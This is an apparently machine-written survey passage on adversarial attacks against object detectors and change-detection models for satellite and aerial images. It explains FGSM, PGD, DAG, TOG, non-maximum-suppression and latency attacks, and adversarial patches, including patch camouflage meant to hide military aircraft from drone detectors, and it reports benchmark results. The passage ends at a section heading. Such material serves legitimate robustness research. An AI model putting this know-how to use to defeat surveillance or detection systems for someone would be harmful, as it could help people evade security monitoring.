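# Adversarial attacks on object detection and change detection in satellite and aerial images

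## What are object detection, change detection and adversarial attacks?

Object detection and change detection are two of the main tasks neural networks do on satellite and aerial images. An object detector finds things such as aircraft, ships and cars in one image and draws a box around each. A change-detection model compares two images of the same place taken on different dates and marks the differences. An adversarial attack is a deliberate alteration of the input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong output. Researchers first developed these attacks against models that put a single label on a whole image, then extended them to detectors and, much later, to change detection. There is now a lot of evidence on attacks against object detectors for overhead images, but the evidence on change detection is limited and recent. In *On the Adversarial Robustness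 of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) still call the area less explored than work on single images.

### One airfield, three kinds of output

Given an aerial image of a small airfield with a runway, two hangars and four parked aircraft, a scene classifier returns one label for the whole image, such as "airport" with a confidence of 0.97. An object detector returns a list in which each entry has a box position, a class name and a score. A good detector returns four entries for the aircraft, and perhaps a fifth with a low score where a fuel truck looks like a small aeroplane.

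A change detector takes a bitemporal pair, which consists of an earlier image (T1) and a later one (T2). Suppose somebody built a third hangar on the grass between the two dates. The detector outputs a map the size of the image that marks every pixel where the new hangar stands. Caye Daudt, Le Saux and Boulch (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Siamese Networks for Change Detection*, define the task as giving each pixel a yes-or-no label from co-registered images, which are aligned so that the same pixel shows the same spot on the ground. They add that what counts as "change" depends on the application. If two of the aircraft have flown off since T1, a model trained to find new buildings should leave those pixels blank, while one trained to follow traffic should mark them.

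Binary change detection only distinguishes changed areas from unchanged ones. Semantic change detection also identifies the land cover before and after, here grass and then building. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, every pixel has a land-cover label at each date and counts as changed if the two labels differ. The final output is two maps, one per date, that keep the labels of the changed pixels and are zero everywhere else. A semantic change detection model can misplace the hangar, or place it correctly but mislabel what was there before.

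Most change detectors use a Siamese encoder, which runs once on each image with identical weights. The encoder is the part of the network that turns pixels into numerical features such as edges and textures. An unchanged hangar yields nearly the same features both times, so a difference in features suggests a difference on the ground. The network then combines the two sets of features, and a decoder turns the result into a map. Caye Daudt and colleagues stacked the two sets in one model and gave the decoder their absolute difference in another. They also built a simpler model that stacks the two images at the start, as if they were extra colour channels, and on some test sets it matched or beat the Siamese models.

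Most mainstream methods are still based on a shared encoder, followed by a fusion step and one decoder, according to *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method drops the explicit comparison and swaps some of the features between the two branches, but it keeps the shared weights. In both designs the final map depends on the images from both dates, so an attacker who can alter only one of them may still be able to affect the map.

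### How to score a detector and a change map

A predicted box rarely fits the true one exactly, so a detection counts as correct if the two boxes overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around an aircraft is 20 by 20 pixels, about right for a 30-metre aircraft at a ground sampling distance (the width on the ground that one pixel covers) of 1.5 metres. If a predicted box of the same size is 5 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 300 of the 500 pixels they cover, for an IoU of 0.6. If it is 10 pixels too far, they share 200 of 600, for an IoU of 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as correct.

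Detectors also tend to propose several boxes for one object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. If three heavily overlapping boxes on one aircraft score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, only the box scoring 0.9 is kept. A box scoring 0.7 on the next aircraft stays because it barely overlaps the first.

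Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes the whole list of boxes in one number. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose the detector returns five boxes for the four aircraft and, ranked by score, they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed aircraft contributes 0, so the average over the four aircraft is 0.69. The mAP is the mean of these averages across all classes. If ships were the only other class and scored 0.51, the mAP would be 0.60. Benchmarks calculate mAP differently, and some average over several IoU thresholds, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. A fall in mAP also doesn't show which kind of error caused it, because missed aircraft, confident false alarms and misplaced boxes all lower it.

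Change maps need a different score, because most of the ground stays the same between two dates. If 5% of the pixels in a scene changed, a model that marks nothing is still right about 95% of them. The F-score (F1) avoids this problem by combining precision P and recall R for the changed pixels alone, as 2PR / (P + R). One of the models of Caye Daudt and colleagues got 94.23% of pixels right on a satellite test set, but its precision was 44.72% and its recall 53.92%, for an F-score of only 48.89%. Newer models are far better, but overall accuracy still hides most of the differences between them. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues on LEVIR-CD, a change-detection benchmark, an older model and one of their own differ by 0.24 percentage points in overall accuracy and by 4.4 points in IoU, which for change maps is computed from marked pixels instead of boxes.

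### How an attack finds its perturbation

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to push down a loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer y. An attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the image x to push the loss up. In symbols, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound ε is the perturbation budget. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each value change by at most two levels. A classifier's loss L measures the error on a single label, while a detector's loss has separate terms for boxes, classes and objectness (the confidence that a box contains an object). An attacker therefore has more terms to choose from when attacking a detector.

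Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why a change as small as two levels out of 255 can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. For a fixed budget ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of values in the image. As an invented example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 2/255, the sum moves by about 15. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the sum by about 0.03.

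This argument is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though they allowed a large change to each pixel, up to a quarter of the full range. They hypothesized that deep networks fail for the same reason, and their evidence was that an attack based on this hypothesis worked.

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss against the correct answer, and then uses backpropagation, the routine that normally tells training how to change the weights, to find out how the loss responds to each pixel value. Only the sign of that response matters:

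x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

With a budget of 2/255, FGSM changes a pixel value of 120 to 122 if raising it increases the loss, and to 118 if lowering it does. The attack ends after one pass. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation, and a model that withstands it may still fail against a slower, more thorough attack.

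Projected gradient descent (PGD) is that more patient attack. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
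4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the budget is two levels and the step is one level. The pixel might go to 121, then 122, then 123, which exceeds the budget, so the attack returns it to 122. The attack can improve on FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step, and a direction that raises the loss at the start may lower it two steps later. FGSM is the special case of a single step from the original image that uses the full budget.

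Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. The conjecture is unproven, and the test images were small pictures of digits and everyday objects, but it explains why PGD became the usual benchmark.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

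FGSM and PGD in this form touch every pixel a little. An adversarial patch works the other way round: it changes a small area as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest alone. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, write the result as

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p,

where p is the patch, M is a mask with 1 inside the patch area and 0 outside, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker optimises p with gradients as before, often over many images at once, so that one pattern serves for all of them.

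A digital attack edits the image file after the sensor has recorded it. A physical attack changes the scene beforehand, for instance with a printed sheet on an aircraft's wing. Mei and colleagues point out that faint perturbations across a whole image do not work as physical attacks because a camera cannot pick them up. Such small brightness changes also cannot be painted over a large area of ground. Physical attacks therefore mostly use patches. Many experiments paste a patch into image files without ever printing it, and these count as digital attacks.

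Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. An attacker without the parameters can send the target many trial images and estimate the gradients from its outputs, or can mount a transfer attack, which means optimising the image on a substitute model and hoping it also fools the target. How well an attack transfers depends a good deal on the method. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) used FGSM on one network, ResNet18, to make adversarial images from a set of aerial scenes called AID. ResNet18 mislabelled 82% of them, and eight other networks mislabelled between 23% and 39%.

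In the same experiment, an iterative version of FGSM fooled ResNet18 nearly 100% of the time and the other networks 48% to 76% of the time. By the paper's formulas, it took five steps, each as large as FGSM's single step, so part of the gain may come from a larger total change to the image. Xu and Ghamisi then designed an attack to transfer between networks. They reasoned that the early layers of different networks compute similar features, so they pushed those features towards the features of a blend of ten images from different classes. Images made this way on ResNet18 fooled the other eight networks 76% to 92% of the time. An attacker's ignorance of the target network therefore gives some protection, but testing with a weak attack can overstate it.

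Attackers also differ in whether they know about a model's defence. A defence-aware attacker optimises against the defended model, which is a harder test than reusing adversarial images made for the undefended model.

All of these attacks happen after training and change only the model's input, not its parameters. *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes such attacks, known as evasion, from poisoning, in which the attacker adds malicious examples to the training data. Poisoning involves different methods and defences, and the experiments in the following sections do not include it.

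### The first attacks on overhead images

In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiments on visible-light satellite images. They attacked a scene classifier by digitally pasting a square patch into the centre of each image. To simulate patches laid on the ground, they made them 30 to 50 metres wide, scaled using the ground sampling distance in each image's metadata. They tested on 66 places with at least eight images each, because a real patch would have to keep working across satellite passes as crops grow and the light changes.

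An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen, such as "hospital" for a place of worship. When Czaja and colleagues optimised the patch on one image of a place, the attack succeeded in 12% of images with the smallest patch and 19% with the largest. Optimising on four images of the place raised the range to between 31% and 53%. These rates cover whole sequences, including the images the patch was optimised on, so they probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. The error rate reached 67% when any wrong label counted. Patches did worse on large sites such as stadiums and shopping malls, where a patch of fixed size in metres fills fewer pixels.

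Chen and colleagues followed with pixel-wide perturbations, using FGSM and an iterative variant. In one example, a classifier correctly labelled an airplane image with 99.81% confidence, then labelled it a beach with 99.87% confidence after the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's confidence was above 70% both before and after it. Success rates varied widely across networks and datasets. Attacks on ResNet50 succeeded for 86% of the images in one dataset and 14% to 16% in two larger ones, while attacks on InceptionV1 succeeded for about 1% or less. (One InceptionV1 result appears as 11.11%, but the count beside it, 94 out of 25,200 images, works out at 0.37%.)

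Chen and colleagues concluded that datasets with more varied features make models safer. That may be true, but the vulnerable ResNet50 was also the least accurate of the three models on new images, scoring 79% compared with 100% on its training images. Overfitting could explain part of its vulnerability. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the wrong labels fall mostly into a few classes, especially beach.

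Later work showed that a single perturbation can work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained one pattern per network that changed pixel values by at most 10 levels out of 255. They added the patterns to about 9,000 images not used in training them. Each of the four networks mislabelled 95% to 97% of these images when tested with its own pattern. Patterns trained on a different network still worked on 72% to 93% of the images. Wang and colleagues use "universal" to mean one pattern for many images, while Xu and Ghamisi use it for images that fool many models.

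Czaja and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by suggesting object detection and change detection as the next targets to try. Researchers have since attacked object detectors with digital perturbations and patches, and have run physical trials. In 2026, Yu and colleagues cited recent work on physical attacks against models that detect changed buildings, but they found no existing test suited to semantic change detection.

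## How does an attack on a classifier become an attack on a detector?

A classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack succeeds if that answer is wrong. A detector scores thousands of possible boxes and returns only a few. YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that many attack papers target, lays three grids over a 416 by 416 pixel image, with 13, 26 and 52 cells along each side, and predicts three boxes per cell. That makes 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 candidates. Each has a position, a size, an objectness score and a probability for every class. YOLOv3 multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability to get the box's confidence, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Daedalus*, a paper on attacking the step that removes duplicate boxes.

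### Why changing one label is not enough

Suppose three overlapping candidate boxes on a parked aircraft have confidences of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.61, and the detector drops every box below 0.5. Without an attack, non-maximum suppression keeps the box at 0.92 and deletes the other two. If an attacker lowers the best box's confidence to 0.30, the detector drops that box before suppression starts, and suppression keeps the box at 0.84 instead. The aircraft is still detected, perhaps with a slightly worse box. If the attacker also pushes that box below 0.5, the one at 0.61 replaces it. The aircraft disappears from the output only when all three boxes are below 0.5 and no other candidate has risen above that threshold.

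Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* that an attack changes the pixels around a box as it runs, so another box may appear beside the one it has just suppressed. Their attack therefore matches its targets to the detector's new candidate boxes in every round.

Classifier attacks such as FGSM and PGD work on any loss whose gradient the attacker can compute, and a detector has such a loss. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore goes too far in calling classifier attacks inapplicable to detectors. To attack a detector, the attacker has to change which quantity the attack pushes up or down. Most attacks work on the candidates that go into non-maximum suppression, because non-maximum suppression is a hard-coded rule with no useful gradient.

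### Which part of the loss to attack

During training, a typical detector minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_cls.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives common forms for each loss term. For a candidate box with objectness score p, the objectness term L_obj is −log p if the box should contain an object and −log(1 − p) if it should not. The box term L_box is the sum of the squared errors in position, width and height. The class term L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct class. Real detectors weight the terms differently and often use other error functions, but they divide the loss in much the same way.

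An attacker can choose a term according to the mistake they want:

| Desired mistake | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Objects vanish | Lowers objectness everywhere, as if the image were empty |
| False objects appear | Raises objectness, including on empty ground |
| Objects get the wrong label | Moves the class term towards a chosen label and holds objectness and boxes in place |
| Boxes shift or change size | Moves the box term away from the true position and size |

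Some attacks on overhead images use the box term. The attack in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2023) includes a "box drifting" loss that pushes predicted boxes away until they no longer overlap their original positions. A box that drifts off an aircraft lowers the detector's score twice, because the aircraft counts as missed and the box counts as a false alarm. *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation* (2024) instead deforms the boxes predicted by YOLO detectors.

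A shifted box can also count as a vanished object. *ColorFD* (2026), which attacks overhead detectors with patches, counts an object as vanished if every predicted box of its class has an IoU with the true box below a set threshold. A high success rate for vanishing may therefore include aircraft that the detector still found but located slightly inaccurately.

Attackers can also raise the whole loss at once. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, do this for YOLOv8 and several other detectors, but change only the pixels inside the predicted boxes. This leaves the background unchanged but may weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues let a PGD attack change all of an overhead image, the detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (mAP50) was 10.0. It was 54.4 when they confined the attack to the objects, so much of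 that attack's strength seems to have come from pixels outside the objects.

### Dense Adversary Generation

One early answer to the problem of many candidates was Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Its first stage, the region proposal network, suggests regions that may contain something. The second stage labels each region and adjusts its box. DAG treats every proposal as a small classification problem and attacks them all together:

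1. Keep the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Pair each class with a randomly chosen wrong class for this image. All the aircraft might get the label "ship", for instance.
3. Find the proposals that the detector still labels correctly.
4. For these proposals, add up the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, and compute the gradient of this sum for every pixel value.
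5. Change the image in the direction that lowers the sum, scaled so that no value moves by more than half a brightness level.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when the detector labels no proposal correctly or after 150 rounds.

In symbols, the attack minimises

Σₙ [f(correct class of n) − f(wrong class of n)],

where f is the detector's raw class score and the sum runs over the proposals it still gets right. Proposals that already have a wrong label drop out, so later rounds concentrate on the ones that hold out.

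The region proposal network also runs on the altered image and may propose new boxes that the attack did not target. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking far more boxes than the detector normally uses. While computing the perturbation, they raised the overlap threshold for the proposal network's non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. Almost any new box was then only a few pixels away from one that the attack had already caused the detector to misclassify, and it was usually misclassified too. Attacks computed with more proposals were stronger.

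On a test set of everyday photographs, DAG cut the mAP of one Faster R-CNN model from 69.14% to 5.92%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, mAP was 68.68%, so the damage came from the pattern, not the amount of noise. The attack took 41 rounds on average for this model. Each round changes a pixel value by at most half a level, so 41 rounds can change it by at most about 21 levels out of 255.

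DAG uses only the class term and needs a list of proposals. Chow and colleagues note that it cannot directly attack one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which predict boxes and labels in a single pass without a proposal stage.

### The TOG family

Chow and colleagues' own attacks, called TOG (targeted objectness gradient), work with the detector's training loss, so they do not need proposals. Each step has the same form as PGD:

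x′ ← clip[x′ − α · sign(∇L*(x′, O*))].

O* is the list of detections the attacker wants, L* is the part of the loss that measures the distance from O*, α is the step size, and "clip" brings the image back within the perturbation budget.

To make objects vanish, TOG sets O* to an empty list and minimises the objectness term. In the parked aircraft example, if the class probabilities are close to 1, the three objectness scores are also about 0.92, 0.84 and 0.61. Since no box should contain an object, a candidate with objectness score p adds −log(1 − p) to the loss, which gives 2.53, 1.83 and 0.94. If the network computes the score with the usual sigmoid function, the slope of this term with respect to the network's raw output is p. A candidate at 0.92 therefore contributes to the image gradient with weight 0.92, one at 0.61 with weight 0.61, and a patch of grass at 0.01 hardly at all. Each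 step pushes down all three aircraft scores at once, so the attack doesn't have to suppress the top box before it can act on the next-best one.

To create false objects, TOG uses the same term with the sign reversed. By the same arithmetic, candidates that already have some objectness should have the most influence at first. A fuel truck that looks a little like an aeroplane should therefore be easier to turn into a false aeroplane than bare concrete.

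To cause mislabelling, TOG keeps the correct boxes in O*, replaces their labels with wrong ones and minimises the full loss. Chow and colleagues used this to make a detector label stop signs as umbrellas in a street scene while it still found the person and the car. The untargeted version raises the full loss for the correct detections without aiming for a particular outcome, and the errors vary from image to image.

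### Patches that lower the highest objectness score

DAG and TOG compute faint perturbations across an image. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied the idea of lowering objectness to a printed patch. They wanted a piece of cardboard, about 40 centimetres square, that would hide anyone who held it from the detector YOLOv2. In each round they pasted the current patch onto many photographs of people, at a fixed place relative to each person's box, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise. They ran the detector and took the highest objectness score in each image. Then they used the gradient of that score to adjust the colours of the patch while leaving the detector's parameters alone. (The full loss had two more terms, which favoured printable colours and smooth transitions.)

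Minimising only the highest score still forces the patch to keep every box's score low, because the optimiser recomputes the maximum in every round. Once the aircraft box falls from 0.92 to below the second box's 0.84, the second box supplies the gradient, and then the third.

Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the "person" class score, and the product of class score and objectness. They compared the patches by recall at a fixed confidence threshold. Recall without a patch was 100% because the reference boxes came from the detector itself. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87%, the class-score patch to 78%, the product patch to 39% and the objectness patch to 26%.

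The class-score patch probably did badly because when "person" becomes less likely, another class can take its place and the box stays. One of the patches that used the class score came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering objectness removes the box whatever its label. The tests used ground-level photographs of pedestrians, so the percentages do not carry over to aircraft seen from above, but the reasoning about the loss should.

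Later work has kept this loop but changed how the patch is trained. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) argues that random changes to the whole overhead image during training cause errors unrelated to the patch. Its method varies only the area around the target, which makes the loss steadier and the patch more effective on other detectors.

Some newer attacks don't need gradients from the target detector. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses only the detector's scores, and searches for the patch's position and size as well as its colours. *ColorFD* uses finite differences on overhead images. It changes a patch setting slightly, measures how the detector's output changes, and uses this to estimate which way to adjust the setting.

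### Turning non-maximum suppression against the detector

For an attacker who wants objects to vanish, non-maximum suppression is an obstacle. It can also be the target. Boxes that don't overlap all survive suppression, and the Daedalus attack exploits this. For the classes under attack, its cheapest version minimises the average of

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)².

The first part keeps the candidates confident enough to pass the threshold, and the second makes them smaller. Suppose two candidates on an aircraft are 20 by 20 pixels, with centres 4 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so suppression with a threshold of 0.5 removes one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 3 by 3 pixels without moving their centres, they no longer overlap and the detector reports both. Wang, Li and colleagues report that, at full strength, 99.9% of the output is false positives and mAP falls to zero.

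An attack can also slow the detector while preserving the real detections. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, trained one perturbation that can be applied to many images and adds large numbers of phantom candidates. The suppression step then takes longer, and because the original objects are still in the output, a user may not notice the attack for some time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites a later method, Overload, that increased the processing time for a single image tenfold.

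These attacks depend on non-maximum suppression, which newer detectors increasingly do without. Detection transformers don't use it, and neither does *YOLO26* (2026), a one-stage detector. Without it, there is no queue of duplicate boxes in which the next one can take over. Objects can still vanish if an attack lowers the detector's confidence in them.

### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors as targets

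A one-stage detector produces all its candidates in a single dense output, and an attacker can target them through their objectness or class scores. A two-stage detector can be attacked at either stage. DAG changes the labels in the second stage. RAP, another early method that Chow and colleagues describe, attacks the proposal network. It lowers the objectness of the proposals and gives them wrong positions, so the second stage receives few usable proposals.

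Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, perhaps because each of their features depends on a smaller part of the image. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on detectors for everyday photographs and on detectors for DOTA, a dataset of overhead images, and found no consistent ranking. On the photographs, three of the four two-stage detectors kept an mAP50 of only 0.8 to 3.1, while the one-stage detectors kept 5.0 to 11.2. On DOTA, three of the four two-stage detectors kept 20.8 to 23.1, while the one-stage detectors kept 4.9 to 10.2. The fourth, Oriented R-CNN, kept 4.0, the lowest of the eight DOTA models.

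A detection transformer such as DETR has a fixed set of queries, each of which returns either one object or "no object". It has no dense objectness map to suppress, so an attacker who wants objects to vanish can instead raise the probability of "no object". In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) adapted FGSM and PGD to DETR using only its class predictions, and found it about as vulnerable as older detectors. They then built a stronger attack that also uses the losses from DETR's intermediate layers.

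*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) targets the attention weights in a transformer's encoder, without using the detector's loss. These weights determine how much each part of the image draws on every other part. The attack runs the detector on the clean image to find the places inside the detected boxes, then uses PGD to push the attention weights there towards a useless pattern, such as equal weight on everything. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, this cut DETR's mAP on everyday photographs from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise within the same budget left it at 39.9.

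In the same comparison, DAG and RAP left DETR with an mAP of 28.6 and 24.7, respectively, despite perturbation budgets about twice as large. Their perturbations were generated on other models, while the new attack had access to DETR's own gradients, so these scores don't show that transformers are robust. A 2025 attack called AFOG, which also had access to DETR's gradients but used an ordinary detection loss, lowered DETR's mAP to 4.1.

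How well a perturbation transfers between detectors seems to depend a good deal on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Xie and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017. A perturbation made for a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, lowered the mAP of a detector with the same type of backbone from 68.88% to 56.33%. One made for another detector with a different backbone lowered it only to 66.63%. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer models, where perturbations transfer between similar networks even if one detects objects and the other segments images. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use may therefore be able to build a fairly effective attack by guessing its backbone.

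### What rotated boxes add

Ships, lorries and aircraft can point in any direction when seen from above. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021), which presents benchmarks on DOTA, argues that upright boxes cannot locate long objects such as ships precisely. Suppose a ship measures 60 by 10 pixels and lies at 45 degrees. It fills only a quarter of its upright box, which is about 50 by 50 pixels. If a second ship of the same size is moored alongside, with their centre lines 12 pixels apart, the two upright boxes have an IoU of 0.52. Non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 would then delete one real ship's box, even without an attack. Rotated boxes would fit the hulls without overlapping.

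A rotated box needs one more number, the angle, which an attacker can also disturb. For long objects, a small error in the angle is enough to cause a miss. Turning the ship's box by 15 degrees about its centre lowers its IoU with the true box to 0.44, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5. The same turn leaves a square box of 20 by 20 pixels with an IoU of 0.82. In principle, an attack could make a detector miss ships by altering only the angle, leaving the position, size and label correct.

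Angles are also awkward to represent. Boxes at 89 and −89 degrees are almost the same rectangle, but their angles differ by 178 degrees. If the detector measures the angle from the longer side, a tiny change in the shape of a nearly square box can change which side is longer and turn the angle by 90 degrees. Designers of rotated-box detectors treat these as training problems. An attacker might be able to exploit them too, but this is a guess.

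Ordinary attacks still work on detectors that predict rotated boxes, although few experiments have tested this. In the most detailed one, Li and colleagues attacked eight rotated-box detectors on DOTA. Their attack changes the width and height of each box, moves it off the object and pushes its label towards "background", but the loss has no separate term for the angle. The detectors' mAP50 still fell from between 74.7 and 86.5 to between 4.0 and 23.1. *FFA*, a 2024 paper, also reports strong attacks on seven rotated-box detectors.

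Perturbations can also transfer between these detectors. Images that Li and colleagues made to fool Oriented R-CNN lowered the mAP50 of a one-stage detector, S²A-Net, from 81.2 to 24.7, and that of a transformer, AO2-DETR, from 85.0 to 32.3. Images made to fool AO2-DETR lowered Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 from 83.3 to 51.5. All three detectors use the same backbone, ResNet50, which may explain some of the transfer.

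It is harder to say whether rotated boxes make a detector more or less vulnerable than upright ones. Li and colleagues ran several older attacks on Faster R-CNN, which uses upright boxes, and Oriented R-CNN, which uses rotated ones. PGD on the box term cut accuracy from 51.0 to 2.4 for Faster R-CNN and from 83.3 to 10.0 for Oriented R-CNN. TOG left them at 3.3 and 12.9, and DAG at 3.3 and 4.5. Oriented R-CNN kept more accuracy each time, but it started much higher and was tested on overhead images, while Faster R-CNN was tested on everyday photographs. A fair test would train the same detector twice on the same overhead images, once with upright boxes and once with rotated ones, and run the same attacks on both.

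## How badly do overhead detectors fail when images are altered digitally?

An attacker who knows a detector's parameters can make it miss nearly every aircraft in a set of overhead images, but some attacks are less effective. Average precision (AP, the score for a single class) fell from 100% to 5.6% in one digital experiment, but only from 92.0% to 71.8% in another. The experiments used different detectors, datasets and patches. They also set the clean baseline differently, which affects the size of each drop.

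### How much of the damage comes from the pattern?

A patch hides part of the aircraft it is placed on, so any pattern would cause some of the fall in AP. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*. They wanted to hide large military assets from drone surveillance without covering them with nets. They attacked YOLOv2 with full access to its parameters and tested on the aircraft in DOTA. They trained patches with the method of Thys and colleagues, but rotated them through all angles because an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction. The finished patterns are mostly circular.

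For each trained patch, they also tested a patch of random noise with the same size and position. They treated the detector's own output on the unaltered images as correct, so the clean AP is 100% by definition. The scores below come from 850 test images.

| Patch, with its width and height relative to the aircraft's box | AP with random noise (%) | AP with trained pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One on the aircraft, 20% | 52.6 | 5.6 |
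| One on the aircraft, 10% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| One on the aircraft, 10%, less colourful | 94.3 | 77.4 |
| Two on the aircraft, 7.5% each | 95.4 | 48.9 |
| One beside the aircraft, 20% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The largest patch did the most damage, but noise alone caused about half of it. The 10% patch is better evidence of an adversarial effect. It covers about 1% of the box, and noise of that size lowered the detector's score by only 6 points, while the trained pattern lowered it by a further 56. Two smaller patches with about the same total area did less damage. Making the pattern less colourful removed most of its effect, which is a problem for an attacker who wants the patch to go unnoticed.

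The patch's displayed size also matters. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the pattern trained at 20% to 10%, AP was 70.3%, compared with 37.8% for the pattern trained at 10%. They expected printed patches to work about as well as digital ones, because the training included changes in scale, rotation, noise and contrast, but they did not print any to test this.

### One pattern for aircraft of many sizes

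A patch with a fixed number of pixels may be too small to affect the detection of an airliner but large enough to cover a light aircraft completely. *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore trained one pattern and resized it to fit each aircraft. The attack was white-box and targeted YOLOv3.

To train the pattern, they deleted the aircraft from the ground-truth labels and minimised the detector's usual confidence loss. This works like TOG's vanishing attack, except that ships and other objects keep their labels, so training doesn't push the pattern to hide them. The AP for other classes fell by only 1.4 points on DOTA and 3.3 points on NWPU VHR-10, a smaller dataset of overhead images.

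For aircraft, AP fell from 93.1% to 44.9% on DOTA, from 88.1% to 64.2% on NWPU VHR-10 and from 92.0% to 71.8% on RSOD, a third overhead dataset. The paper's abstract gives these falls as 48.2%, 23.9% and 20.2%, meaning percentage points. Relative to the clean scores, the detector lost 52%, 27% and 22% of its AP.

Lu and colleagues did not test a random pattern, but they did test the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues, resized in the same way. It left AP at 65.4% on DOTA, 72.7% on NWPU VHR-10 and 78.3% on RSOD. Covering the same area with random noise would presumably lower AP by no more than this patch did. At least 20.5 of the 48.2 points lost to Lu and colleagues' own patch on DOTA are therefore probably due to its pattern, but on RSOD the minimum is only 6.5 of 20.2 points.

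They also varied the pattern's resolution before resizing. AP on DOTA was 62.3% with a 10 by 10 pixel pattern, 44.9% with 30 by 30 and 49.0% with 50 by 50. By the paper's formula, the patch is the same size on the aircraft in every case, so the differences in AP reflect the amount of detail in the pattern.

The images used to train the patches and those used to test them all came from the datasets' training sets. This is a weakness because the detectors had probably seen the test images before, which may have raised the clean scores.

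### Faint changes to the most sensitive parts of an object

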